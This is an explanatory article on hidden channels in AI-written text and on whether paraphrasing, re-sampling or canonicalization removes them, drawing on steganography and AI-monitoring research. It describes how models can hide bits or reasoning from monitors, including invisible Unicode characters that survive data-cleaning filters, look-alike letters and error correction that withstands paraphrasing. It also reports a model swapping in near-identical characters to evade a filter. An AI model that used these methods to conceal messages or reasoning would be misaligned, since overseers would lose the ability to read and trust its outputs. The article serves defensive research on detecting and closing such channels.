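# Which hidden channels in AI-written text paraphrasing and rewriting can close

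## Hidden channels in AI-written text and the three ways of rewriting it

A hidden channel in a text is any feature that conveys information to some receiver but that an ordinary reader does not notice or cannot read. Sending messages this way is called steganography, and people did it long before computers, with secret ink, dotted letters and prearranged phrases. Large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, can do it too. They write one word or word fragment at a time, often choosing among several equally good candidates, and any such choice can carry information unrelated to the subject of the text. A common defence is to rewrite the model's text before any person or program uses it.

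The standard picture of the problem dates from 1984, when the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described two accomplices in separate cells. They can write to each other only through a warden, who carries their letters on condition that he can read everything in them. To plan an escape, the prisoners need innocent-looking letters that contain a hidden message. Because the warden might forge letters, the prisoners attach to each one a string of bits that proves it genuine, and in Simmons's solution they hide the message in that string. Simmons's *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* explains that they can use *l* of the *r* authentication bits for the hidden message without changing the open text, which leaves *r* − *l* bits of protection against forgery. *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) explains that the story had a practical purpose. The United States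 and the Soviet Union wanted sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report, say, the number of missiles without also secretly revealing their location.

A passive warden reads the traffic and raises the alarm if something looks wrong, while an active warden alters the traffic to remove any covert message, whether or not he has spotted one. Anderson and Petitcolas give the example of a wartime-style postal censor who changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, which prompted the reply "is father dead or deceased?" The sentence still meant the same thing, but the exact word had evidently mattered to the recipient. Anyone who rewrites AI-written text before passing it on is an active warden.

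Reading the messages can fail to reveal a hidden channel. In *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026) had a small language model read invented incident reports and write short messages routing each one. Every report also contained one private bit that the routing did not need. The sender drafted up to sixteen ordinary messages and sent one that matched the bit under a public rule. A receiver applying the rule recovered the bit in all 8,192 test rounds, while routing accuracy hardly changed (98.60%, against 98.90% for an honest sender). Monitors that checked the messages' structure, their characters or how surprising their wording was did no better than chance. A monitor given the selection rule did well once it could pool sixteen messages, but a more careful version of the sender brought it close to chance too.

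Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that leaking even one bit can matter, because many decisions depend on a single fact about a person, such as whether they are likely to default on a loan or belong to a protected category. A sender that can choose what to leak will use its one bit for that fact.

### Who receives the message

The receiver may be another model. Pandey and colleagues consider an assistant on someone's own device that has access to private email and health records and hands routine tasks to a second model in the cloud. If the assistant is compromised, it could hide information about those records in sensible requests to the cloud model.

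The recipient of a hidden message may also be the same model, later in the same text. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and this text, the chain of thought, helps people check what a model is doing. In encoded reasoning, the model hides some of its steps in that text and uses them further on without the reader seeing them. Roger and Greenblatt (2023) demonstrated this on a small scale in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*. They trained GPT-3.5-Turbo to give political answers that agreed with the user's views, which the model had to infer from a birth year and a remark about a past president. To do this, it first had to work out the year of an election. The training taught the model to open its answer with one of eighteen bland sentences, each standing for one election year. With these openings, the model matched the user's views 80% of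 the time, up from 54% when it answered directly. Randomly chosen openings gave no such gain.

Terminology varies. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, use "encoded reasoning" only for illegible text that isn't disguised as innocent, and call the concealed kind "steganographic reasoning". They write that nobody has yet observed steganographic reasoning in a production model. Perhaps current training does little to reward it, models have too little control over their chain of thought, or the skill is hard to acquire.

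The remaining receiver is a model that trains on the text, and it does not need to decode anything. In subliminal learning, a "student" model picks up a trait of the "teacher" model that wrote its training data, even though the data never mention the trait.

When text has to be rewritten depends on its receiver. Messages between two models can be rewritten in transit, and training data can be rewritten at any time before training starts. A chain of thought is harder to handle because the model reads its own words as it writes them. Rewriting the finished text would protect later readers but would not affect reasoning that has already happened, so Roger and Greenblatt propose paraphrasing at several points during the reasoning.

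### Four kinds of channel

Suppose a bank uses one language model to condense loan applications and another to accept or reject them on the strength of the summary. The bank forbids any mention of where applicants were born. One summary runs:

> The applicant earns $52,000 a year and has held the same job for six years. Monthly expenses leave a small surplus.

The spacing could reveal the birthplace, with two spaces after the first full stop meaning "born abroad" and one space meaning "born here". Hardly anyone would notice the difference. This is an example of a code that people already know. Such codes also include invisible characters, lookalike letters, ciphers and set phrases.

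The word "earns" could carry the same information. If the two models had trained together, with a penalty for mentioning birthplace and a reward for getting the decision "right", the first might have come to write "earns" for one group and "makes" for the other, and the second to act on the difference. This would be a private code, which models acquire through training or interaction without any person designing it. There would be no codebook to find, and a reader would have to compare a great many summaries even to suspect the code existed. The spacing and the verb are both surface codes, because changing them doesn't change the summary's meaning.

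Statistical traces are fainter. They can pass on a disposition of the model that wrote the text, but only through a large body of text. Suppose the summarizing model has a bias against applicants born abroad, and that this bias very slightly affects its choice of words on every subject. No single summary would reveal the bias, but a new model trained on ten thousand of them might acquire it, even if the bank had deleted every reference to nationality.

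Finally, the summary mentions six years in the same job when it could have mentioned the size of the loan. Both facts are true, but if the choice between them depends on birthplace, it carries information about birthplace. Hiding information in what a text says, through its facts, examples or framing, is called semantic steganography. Anderson and Petitcolas describe a version for human authors, in which the places named in a short story, and their order, encode a message. A writer could tie those places so closely to the plot that nobody could change them without reworking the whole story.

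These categories overlap because known and private codes are defined by who made the code, while traces and semantic messages are defined by where the signal lies. The short-story code, for example, is semantic, but a person designed it. People also design watermarks, which nudge a model's word choices according to a secret key so that its text can be recognized later from its word frequencies. And a model can arrive by itself at a trick that people know well. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which training against a filter for banned characters led a model to replace them with near-identical ones from elsewhere in Unicode. Anwar and colleagues sort channels only by location, into formatting, wording and meaning, and have planted codes of each kind in loan summaries. Location often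 matters more to a rewriter than who made the code, but a private code is harder to look for and harder to tell from an innocent habit.

### Three ways to rewrite

Paraphrasing a text means rewording it while trying to keep its meaning. A paraphrase of the bank's summary might read: "With an income of $52,000 and six years in one post, the applicant has a little left over each month." This removes the double space and the word "earns", and the word frequencies now depend more on the paraphraser than on the original model. The six years remain because a faithful paraphrase is supposed to keep them.

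Re-sampling replaces all or part of the text with a new sample from a model that has no access to the hidden message. The bank could give a different model the application itself, with the birthplace deleted, and ask for a new summary: "Income of $52,000 covers the applicant's regular outgoings. The loan would come to about a quarter of a year's pay." The new model selects facts independently, so even the semantic message is lost.

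Having a second model write the text from scratch also discards anything useful the first model had noticed, so the bank might have little reason to pay for the first model. Roger and Greenblatt measured this loss on mathematics questions. In one condition, "CoT Regeneration", the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote new reasoning from scratch, and GPT-4's final answer was then attached to it. In another, GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrased GPT-4's own reasoning while seeing the question. Paraphrasing kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage in quality and did better than regeneration. Re-sampling can also be partial. Anwar and colleagues describe tandem training, in which a weaker model supplies some of the words while a stronger one is writing, so that the stronger model learns to reason in a form the weaker one can continue.

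Canonicalization maps all texts that count as equivalent to one standard form. The bank's summary might become a form with the entries "income 52,000; years in job 6; monthly surplus small". This removes any information hidden in the spacing or the choice of verbs. It removes information hidden in the choice of facts only if every applicant's form has the same entries and they can be filled in from a source other than the summary. Otherwise, an entry left empty because the summary omitted a fact would reveal the birthplace just as well as the omission did.

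How much hidden information a standard form removes depends on which variants its designer treats as equivalent. Anderson and Petitcolas group such variants into equivalence classes. "Is able" and "can" belong to one class, and always using the same one removes whatever the choice between them might have encoded. *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (2026) applies this to structured messages between programs, where the order of the fields or the choice between two names for the same field can carry bits unless a fixed schema allows only one version. The system in Metere's *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) widens the classes in stages. It standardizes characters and spacing, then synonyms and active or passive voice, and finally has a model rephrase the whole message, at which point canonicalization becomes paraphrasing.

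Pandey and colleagues tested a very strict form of rewriting on their incident-routing messages. A program read the destination from each message and passed on either one of sixteen fixed strings or a rejection. Recovery of the private bit fell from 100% to 49.95%, about chance level, and the receiver made exactly the same routing decisions as before. A sender could still leak something by deliberately sending reports to the wrong place, but this would cause visible errors. The method works for a receiver that needs only one of seventeen possible messages, but not for one that needs free text.

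### Why the rewriter has to be independent

Rewriting doesn't remove a hidden message if the rewriter preserves the code. A simple program that fills in a form won't do this on purpose, but a language model might write a fluent paraphrase with the message intact if it can read the message and has some reason to keep it. A model that knows the code could also use that knowledge to delete the message, but it is hard to be sure that a capable model would. Roger and Greenblatt therefore want a paraphraser too weak to read the hidden information and keep it, and in most of their experiments they used GPT-3.5-Turbo to paraphrase text written by GPT-4.

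A rewriter can also pass on a code unintentionally. Models from the same family may share habits, so a word choice that looks odd to an outsider may look natural to a related model. Anwar and colleagues found a hint of this when they trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher. Other models based on GPT-4.1, without that training, extracted more information from the text than models based on the newer GPT-5 did. Shared habits could explain the difference, but so could stricter safety rules in GPT-5.

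The rewriter may even introduce a hidden channel itself. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told a model to love dolphins and had it paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals. A second copy of the model, trained on those paraphrases, named dolphins as its favourite 19 percentage points more often than a copy trained on a neutral model's paraphrases. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports the same kind of transfer, with tigers, in a different model. So a bank that used a biased paraphraser to clean its summaries could add one channel while removing another.

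A paraphraser's weakness and its unrelatedness to the model that wrote the text guard against different failures, and a small model from the same family is weak but not unrelated. Weakness also has a drawback, which Roger and Greenblatt illustrate with a large prime number in a piece of cryptographic code. A weak paraphraser may well identify the number as a possible hiding place but be unable to produce another large prime. In ordinary code, it may be unable to determine whether two function calls can be swapped safely, so it has to leave their order unchanged, along with anything that order encodes. They expect the problem to grow if the best models in use become much more capable than the best models that cannot do steganography.

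## What rewriting removes in principle, and how the remainder is measured

Even an independent paraphraser that never preserves a code on purpose may let some hidden information through. Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication sets an upper limit on how much. It measures information in bits. One bit settles a question with two equally likely answers, and three bits settle a choice among eight equally likely options, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The entropy of a message M, written H(M), is the uncertainty about M before anyone reads the text, and H(M|A) is the uncertainty that remains after someone reads a text A. The difference, I(M;A) = H(M) − H(M|A), is the mutual information between message and text. It equals H(M) if the text reveals the message completely, and zero if the text reveals nothing about it.

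### The limit for an ideal rewriter

The argument begins by sorting texts into classes with the same meaning, as Anderson and Petitcolas did with "is able" and "can". Write c(A) for the class of the original text A. An ideal rewriter produces a new text A' that depends on A only through c(A), so it treats two originals with the same meaning in exactly the same way. The message can then reach the new text by only one route, from M to A to c(A) to A'. No step in such a chain can restore information about M that an earlier step lost. This is the data-processing inequality, and here it gives

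I(M;A') ≤ I(M;c(A)).

Rewriting removes any message hidden in the wording but can preserve one hidden in the choice of meaning. This limit applies to every receiver, however clever. If sender and receiver share a secret key, the same inequality holds once the key is counted as something the receiver already knows. The inequality can fail if the rewriter gets the message another way, for instance from the loan applicant's original file.

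Suppose a model writes an explanation of a principle and illustrates it with one of eight equally good examples. At three places in the text, it can also use either of two synonyms. These choices allow 8 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 different texts, so a receiver who knows the code can read up to 6 bits. Ideal rewriting preserves the example but removes any information carried by the synonyms. The receiver can then distinguish only eight classes of text, one for each example, and read up to 3 bits.

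Those 3 bits are the most that can remain. Rewriting would erase a three-bit message hidden entirely in the synonyms, but a sender who expected the rewriter could keep the whole message by hiding it in the choice of example instead.

Canonicalization and random paraphrasing both reach the limit. A canonicalizer always writes the same one of the eight wordings for each class, so only eight texts can come out. An ideal random paraphraser picks one of the eight wordings at random, regardless of the original wording. All 64 texts can still come out, but the synonyms in them depend only on the paraphraser's random choices. In practice, a canonicalizer is easier to check, because a tester can give it two wordings from the same class and see whether the outputs match. A random paraphraser might slightly favor the original wording, and detecting this would take many samples.

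The share of words that a paraphraser changes is a poor guide to how much hidden information it removes. Suppose a program replaces every "earns" with "makes" and every "makes" with "earns", and does the same for all other pairs of synonyms. Every text now looks different, but each of the 64 originals still has its own output, so all 6 bits survive and the receiver can recover them by swapping the words back. *Conditional probing* (2021), a paper on measuring the information in a neural network's internal representations, gives the general rule that if there are no restrictions on the decoder, two representations are equally useful whenever a one-to-one mapping connects them.

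Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, proved a version of the limit for language models. They assume the model first picks a fact to express and then picks words for it. An ideal paraphraser keeps the fact but picks new words at random, so the hidden channel can carry no more than the entropy of the choice of fact, which they call semantic entropy. They expect real channels to carry less, partly because the words don't always identify the fact behind them. For example, "She has wings" could be a metaphor or a description of a bird.

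Wider classes would lower the limit. A rewriter that treated the eight examples as interchangeable and always used the first would remove all 6 bits. But it would have to establish that the examples are equally good. Motwani and colleagues describe a case much like that of the function calls in code. An agent's messages may reflect the order in which it carries out a task, and that order may depend on events the rewriter cannot observe.

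### Imperfect rewriting as noise

Unlike the ideal paraphraser, real ones keep some of the original words, either out of habit or because there is no good alternative. Information theory can treat such a rewriter as noise on a communication line. *Perfectly Secure Steganography* models an active warden this way and gives the example of a network that jams the timing of its data packets to disrupt any messages hidden there.

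Suppose a text contains many two-way wording choices, each carrying one hidden bit, and rewriting flips each bit independently with probability p. The capacity per position is then

C = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

For p = 0.4, H(p) is about 0.971, which leaves 0.029 bits per position. A receiver who reads a single position will be right only 60% of the time, but a thousand positions can carry about 29 bits, enough to pick out one entry in a list of 500 million.

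| Chance that rewriting flips a bit | Receiver's accuracy per bit | Capacity per position (bits) | Limit for 1,000 positions (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.531 | 531 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 0.189 | 189 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 0.029 | 29 |
| 0.45 | 55% | 0.007 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 40% | 0.029 | 29 |

To use this capacity, the sender needs error correction, which spreads each bit of the message over many positions. The crudest kind is repetition. If the sender repeats one bit at 100 positions and the receiver takes a majority vote, the vote will be wrong about 2% of the time, so 1,000 positions can carry ten fairly reliable bits. Shannon proved that better codes, if long enough, can come arbitrarily close to capacity with arbitrarily few errors. At 1,000 positions, even a very good code would carry well under 29 bits if errors had to be rare. Motwani and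 colleagues cite work by Baranchuk in which error correction withstood simple paraphrasing, even for hidden messages that leave no statistical mark on the text.

As the table shows, halving the receiver's advantage over guessing, from ten percentage points to five, cuts capacity to about a quarter. Only a flip rate of exactly 0.5 closes the channel. Above 0.5, capacity rises again, because a receiver that is wrong 60% of the time can reverse its answers and be right 60% of the time.

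The kind of damage matters as well as the amount. If a paraphraser leaves one choice in five alone and redraws the other four at random, half of the redrawn choices match the original by chance, so the flip rate is 0.4 and the limit is again 29 bits per 1,000 positions. But a receiver that could tell which choices the paraphraser had left alone could read those 200 bits directly. If the paraphraser drops or merges sentences, the receiver loses track of which position it is reading. The capacity of a channel that deletes bits without marking where is much harder to calculate.

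Flip rates also depend on what the rewriter knows. *Conceptual Steganography* (2026) hid bits in behaviours within a chain of thought. For one behaviour, labelled "anticipate failure", the bit error rate was about ten times as high when the paraphraser knew which behaviour carried the message. The paper tested this only for that behaviour, with three models and one set of questions. A tenfold increase from 4% to 40%, for example, would cut the capacity per position from 0.76 bits to 0.029.

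A rewriter can't keep adding noise, though, because the text still has to be useful. Researchers who study hidden channels in computer networks call this constraint "minimum requisite fidelity". *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* (2021) explains it as the level of noise from a warden that the people communicating will accept.

### Capacity and decoder accuracy

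Nobody can calculate the capacity of real AI-written text exactly, because that would require a list of every way a model might encode a message and every way a paraphraser might respond. Researchers instead estimate it from particular senders and receivers. Roger and Greenblatt, for example, count how often a whole message survives rewriting and assume that all the others are completely scrambled. Their estimate is too low if the damaged messages still contain some information.

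*Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy* (2026) applies a capacity formula to an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4 hid one of eight colours in each sentence of excerpts from the novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Decoding gave the right colour for 95.7% of the sentences, and for 54.8% after an adversarial language model rewrote the text again. Guessing would give 12.5%. The estimated capacity fell by almost two-thirds, from about 39 to 14 bits per kilobyte, while accuracy fell by less than half.

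Paraphrasing also pushed the decoded colours toward black, so the errors were not spread evenly across the colours. In the extreme case where every wrong answer was "black", any other answer would be right, and a sentence would carry about 1.3 bits. With the same accuracy but evenly spread errors, it would carry only 0.7 bits.

Capacity also takes no account of how much each bit matters, and a single well-chosen bit can be enough to do harm.

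Decoder accuracy is easier to measure, and many experiments report nothing else, but it tests the sender and the receiver together. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, tested them separately. They had three models hide short messages in 7,200 ordinary answers under six encoding rules, then wrote a program that was given each message and checked whether it could be reconstructed from the text. In 168 cases, the program could reconstruct the message although the receiving model had failed.

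The program also missed some hidden messages. One rule required binary code, and Gemini-3.5-Flash recovered 331 of the 400 messages it had hidden under that rule, though the first version of the program found no binary digits in any of those texts. Tailor and colleagues then found that many of the messages could be read from whether each word had an odd or even number of letters, or from which half of the alphabet its first letter was in, although the instructions had mentioned neither method. As a check, they ran the extended program on 1,500 texts paired with unrelated messages, and it found no matches. Such a program can still find only the patterns its designers included.

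Receivers differed widely in how many messages they recovered from the same texts. Of 158 messages hidden in word lengths, Gemini-3.5-Flash recovered 157, GPT-5.4-mini 19 and Claude-Haiku-4.5 only one. A researcher who tested only Claude might have concluded that the texts contained almost no hidden messages. On a set of 72 texts with various codes, instructions on how to extract the hidden symbols raised Claude's score from 5 to 57 and GPT's from 16 to 30.

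Accuracy can also overstate what a text contains. Tailor and colleagues edited 58 texts to change one letter of the hidden message, turning "me" into "ne", for example. Gemini returned the original message in 44 cases and the altered one in four. When they replaced the whole message, Gemini returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases. In the first test, Gemini was probably correcting an unfamiliar string to a familiar word. A hidden word might therefore survive rewriting that would ruin a random string of the same length.

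### Fixed and retrained decoders

Rewriting makes decoder accuracy even harder to interpret, because the receiver may have learned the code from the original texts. If it learned that "employment" stands for one nationality and "job" for the other, and a paraphraser consistently replaces "employment" with "career" and "job" with "post", the receiver can only guess, even though the new words still distinguish the two nationalities. A new receiver trained on paraphrased summaries with known answers would soon learn the new pair.

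By the data-processing inequality, a decoder's output can't contain more information about the message than the rewritten text does, but it may contain much less. A decoder trained only on unaltered text therefore gives a lower bound on what survives rewriting. A stricter test is to train a new decoder on rewritten texts and try it on rewritten texts it hasn't seen. If that decoder also fails, the channel is more likely to be closed, though a stronger decoder or more training examples might still recover the message. A sender trained with the paraphraser in place might also learn to put the message in features that the paraphraser keeps.

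Anwar and colleagues tested fixed decoders on loan summaries where the correct decision depended entirely on the applicant's nationality. One decoder relied on the choice between "employment" and "job" and was right every time on unaltered summaries. After an aggressive paraphrase it was right only 38% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. Across 1,000 summaries, that shortfall is too large to be chance. The applicants' finances probably don't explain it either, since they pointed to the correct decision about 70% of the time. The paraphrased wording probably still depended on nationality, but in the opposite direction to the decoder's rule. Reversing the decoder's answers would have made them right 62% of the time.

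With more than two possible messages, a receiver's accuracy can fall to zero while all the information survives. For example, a receiver that always names the next colour on the list instead of the right one is wrong every time, but anyone who notices the pattern can recover every colour.

### Usable information and the steganographic gap

Mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited time and skill. By that measure, a letter in a breakable cipher contains as much information as the same letter in plain language, although it is useless to someone who can't break the cipher. Xu and colleagues introduced a measure that accounts for the reader's limits in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). They specify a family of decoders, such as all models of a certain type, and compare how well the best of them predicts the answer to a question with and without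 the text. The improvement is the text's usable information for that family.

Computation can increase usable information, as when someone deciphers an encrypted letter. Xu and colleagues write that this invalidates the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), a paper on testing datasets with the same measure, says that there is no violation because processing makes existing information easier to use and creates nothing new. The two statements are compatible because the inequality holds for mutual information but not for usable information. A paraphraser that sees only the text therefore can't add information about a hidden message, but it can make the message readable to a model that couldn't read it before.

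Anwar and colleagues build on this idea to define the steganographic gap. They compare a receiver, which may know the code, with a sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't. Both attempt the same task, with and without the suspect text. Let Y be the correct answer, X the information that both models have anyway, and Z the text. The receiver's usable information is

I_rec = U_rec(Y | X, Z) − U_rec(Y | X),

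where U_rec is the best average score the receiver can achieve, for example its accuracy. I_sen is the same quantity for the sentinel, and the gap is

Δ = I_rec − I_sen.

Dividing the gap by I_rec gives the normalized gap, 1 − I_sen / I_rec. When both the gap and I_rec are positive, this is the share of the text's usable information that the receiver can use and the sentinel cannot.

In one test, models had to track a coin through a series of flips. The receiver had learned to write its reasoning with the codewords "Sun" and "East" for heads and "Moon" and "West" for tails. Access to this reasoning raised its accuracy by 52 percentage points. A sentinel that had learned only "Sun" and "Moon" gained 37 points from the same text, so the gap was 15 points, or 0.29 when normalized. With a sentinel that had learned no codewords, the normalized gap was 0.92.

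A rewriter can narrow the gap by keeping the hidden information from the receiver or by making it available to the sentinel too. Anwar and colleagues trained a small paraphraser to reduce the gap in the coin task and penalized it for making the receiver's answers worse. The gap almost vanished because the sentinel's usable information rose substantially while the receiver's held steady, so the paraphrasing exposed the hidden reasoning without removing it.

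Unlike older detection methods, the gap requires no sample of text without hidden messages for comparison. It can reveal a message that leaves no statistical trace, because it depends on what models can do with the text. However, the auditor must be able to show both models the same text and observe their responses safely, and the message must affect those responses during the test. The test would miss a receiver that stored an instruction for later use.

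The measured gap also depends on the choice of task. Anwar and colleagues enciphered the words in solutions to mathematics problems but left the numerals alone. The gap stayed near zero when the task was to find the answer, because the sentinel could work from the numerals, but it was large when the task was to spot remarks about being under evaluation. They also prove that, for any finite set of tasks, a sender with a secret key can hide a message that produces no gap on any of them, because the message concerns something else.

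Another of their proofs concerns missing context. Suppose the sender wants to convey a yes-or-no answer. It flips a coin, with heads standing for yes and tails for no, and hides only whether the coin matches the answer. Without seeing the coin, even the receiver learns nothing about the answer, so the gap is zero. If the receiver later sees the coin, it can work out the answer. A test could miss a channel in the same way if it leaves out a fact that is available in real use.

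A positive gap doesn't prove that anyone hid anything, because the sentinel may be less capable than the receiver or may refuse the task. For example, GPT-5 often returned an empty response to GPT-4.1's enciphered reasoning, and in one condition the normalized gap reached the maximum of 1.00. Conversely, a code that every capable model can read produces no gap, as happened when a model signalled loan decisions through the tone of its summaries.

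Negative gaps also need careful interpretation. After the aggressive paraphrase, the decoder that relied on "employment" and "job" scored 32 percentage points below the sentinel. In theory, a receiver as capable as the sentinel should never do worse, because it could ignore the code and judge the applicant's finances, so this fixed decoder was no longer the best available receiver. The formula is defined for the best receiver, but nobody trained a new decoder on the paraphrased summaries.

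## Codes that people already know: characters, formats, ciphers and set phrases

When people have designed a code, someone can usually specify exactly what it changes in a text, and a program can then reverse those changes by rule. This works best for codes that leave the words unchanged. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography*, Yan, Chu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 148 methods of hiding messages in text. They separate format-based methods, which alter spaces, punctuation or layout, from those that swap words for synonyms or restructure sentences. They write that methods that alter an existing text generally hide little because the text has limited room for changes. Invisible characters are less constrained, since a sender can add them almost anywhere without changing what the reader sees.

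### Invisible characters

Computers store each character as a number, and the Unicode standard assigns the numbers. Some characters are invisible. The zero-width space, for example, can mark word boundaries in Thai, which doesn't put ordinary spaces between words. *Unveiling Unicode's Unseen Underpinnings in Undermining Authorship Attribution* (2025) describes a simple code in which a zero-width space stands for 0 and another invisible character, the zero-width non-joiner, stands for 1. A reader would see an ordinary sentence, but a hex editor, which displays a file's raw contents, would reveal the extra characters.

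Unicode also has a block of "tag" characters, which are invisible copies of the English letters, digits and punctuation marks. Almost no font displays them, according to *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026), yet several leading language models read them as ordinary text and follow instructions written in them. A sender could therefore send such a model a hidden message without agreeing on a code beforehand.

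Ordinary text processing removes few of these characters. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to mark documents so that their owners can later find out whether someone trained a model on them. The researchers tested 235 control and formatting characters and found 130 that had no visible effect in a terminal, a text document or a data file. All 130 survived posting on LinkedIn, Reddit, Wikipedia and GitHub. The researchers also rebuilt six pipelines that developers use to clean training data. Five removed none of the 130 characters, and the sixth, from a dataset called the Pile, removed seven. But PDF files preserved at most 20.

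A filter that removes only some invisible characters leaves the channel open. Each time the sender inserts one of 130 characters, the choice can carry log₂ 130 ≈ 7.02 bits. The Pile's filter leaves 123 characters, which still allow 6.94 bits. When Li and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat text containing the characters, it reproduced only 32 of them, but a choice among 32 can still carry 5 bits. Even if only one kind of invisible character gets past a filter, its presence or absence can carry one bit at each place where it could appear.

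### What normalization removes

Unicode can often store the same visible text in more than one way. The letter Ç can be one character, or a plain C followed by a cedilla. A sender could use the first version for 0 and the second for 1. Unicode normalization removes this choice by converting both to the same sequence, so it is canonicalization in the strict sense. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines four standard forms. One, NFC, merges only variants that represent the same character and should look the same, such as the two versions of Ç, or the ohm sign and the Greek letter omega. Another, NFKC, also merges variants that may look different. It turns a superscript 5 into an ordinary 5 and a non-breaking space into an ordinary space.

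NFKC can damage the text. *Character Model for the World Wide Web*, from the web standards body W3C, gives the example of 8½, which becomes 81/2. In a loan summary, that could corrupt an interest rate. For this reason, the Unicode Consortium warns against applying NFKC blindly to arbitrary text.

None of the four normalization forms changes text made up entirely of ASCII characters, the basic set of unaccented letters, digits and common punctuation. The double space in the bank's summary would survive, as would any message encoded in capital letters or in the choice between hyphens and asterisks as bullet points. A rewriter needs separate rules for these, such as always putting one space after a full stop. W3C adds that normalization neither inserts nor removes the invisible modifiers in emoji. A family emoji, for instance, may be a single character or several people joined by invisible characters,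 and normalization does not convert one into the other.

The timing of normalization also matters. Web pages can represent a character by an escape, a short code made of ordinary letters, digits and symbols. Normalization would leave these escapes unchanged, so W3C's procedure for comparing strings expands them first. In Li and colleagues' tests, the source code of Reddit pages contained all 130 invisible characters as escapes, and the researchers could still recover the information. Joining two normalized texts can also produce one that is not normalized, so a system that assembles a message from parts has to normalize the result.

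### Look-alike letters and incomplete lists

The Cyrillic letter а looks the same as the Latin a, but normalization treats them as different characters. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) defines a separate procedure for detecting such pairs. The procedure splits accented letters into their parts, deletes characters that are normally invisible, replaces every remaining character with a standard representative of its look-alike group, and splits accented letters again. The result is the text's "skeleton". Two strings that look alike, such as "paypal" in Latin letters and the same word with two Cyrillic ones, have the same skeleton.

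Replacing the original text with its skeleton would remove the look-alike code but also damage the text, because the procedure turns the digit 1 into a lower-case l. The Unicode Consortium does not intend skeletons for display. A rewriter could instead use the procedure to find suspicious words and correct or reject them.

Any such procedure depends on its list of look-alike characters. The official list covers 6,565 characters, but *A threat model for Unicode identifier spoofing*, by the blogger paultendo, identifies coverage as its weakness. The Unicode Consortium expects to refine the list over time and has not made scripts in limited use a priority. The list can also conflict with NFKC. *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, by the same blogger, found 31 characters that the two map to different results, so the output may depend on which runs first.

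If a filter allows only a list of permitted characters, its designers don't have to know every dangerous one. W3C recommends printable ASCII for identifiers that only programs will see, and it would also suit fixed messages between two models. It would suit ordinary prose less well, because even an English loan summary may contain a name such as Zoë, and ASCII has no ë.

Other languages need some of the invisible characters. In Persian, the words for "alone" and "bodies" differ only by a zero-width non-joiner. The Unicode Consortium recommends allowing such joining characters only where a language may need them. But most of the Tamil sequences its rules allow look the same with and without the joiner, so a Tamil text could still carry a hidden message. An implementer could prevent this with a special rule that allows the joiner only in the one case where Tamil uses it.

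### Fixed schemas and code formatters

A fixed schema prescribes the structure of a message. If the bank's form has five entries and the sender may choose their order, there are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders, enough for 6.9 bits. A schema that fixes the order removes that capacity. It also has to prescribe how to write each value, because the sender could otherwise hide information in the choice between 52000, 52,000 and 52000.00, which are the same amount.

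Code formatters apply similar rules to computer programs. They typically give a program the same indentation and line breaks however its author typed it. They usually leave variable names and comments unchanged and, like a weak paraphraser, cannot safely reorder function calls. Roger and Greenblatt propose coding standards that leave authors fewer optional choices of this kind, but they are unsure how well standardization would work on code or scientific papers.

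### Paraphrasing text with hidden characters

A paraphraser can remove a character code without a list, because it writes new text. Li and colleagues tested this on 2,000 documents marked with invisible characters. They compared their method with an earlier one that used look-alike letters.

| Change to the text | Invisible marks that survived | Look-alike marks that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Convert everything to lower case | 100% | 0% |
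| Replace words with synonyms (probability 0.5) | 99.9% | 90.7% |
| Swap neighbouring words (probability 0.1) | 99.7% | 1.2% |
| Repeat or delete words at random (probability 0.05) | 58.4% | 0% |
| Paraphrase with a language model | 0% | 0% |
| Translate into French or Russian and back | 0% | 0% |

Replacing words one at a time changed much of the wording but removed few of the invisible marks, which sat between the words. Paraphrasing and translation removed every detectable mark. Li and colleagues point out that paraphrasing or translating a whole training set would take a lot of computing and lower its quality. Deleting the invisible characters by rule takes almost no computing.

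A filter applied after paraphrasing would catch any invisible characters that the paraphraser had copied. A language model can both read and write these characters, and DeepSeek's chatbot reproduced all 130 when Li and colleagues asked it to repeat the text.

### Ciphers in plain sight

Yan and colleagues distinguish cryptography, which hides what a message says, from steganography, which hides that there is a message at all. ROT-13, a simple cipher, replaces each letter with the one thirteen places further along the alphabet, so that "income" becomes "vapbzr". The result is obviously not ordinary English, so a warden can reject it, decipher it or ask for plain language, and doesn't need a subtle rewriter.

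Deciphering ROT-13 preserves the information but makes the text readable to everyone, which closes the steganographic gap just as exposing the coin-flip codewords did. A paraphraser might be unable to decipher a stronger cipher, and could then do little except block the text.

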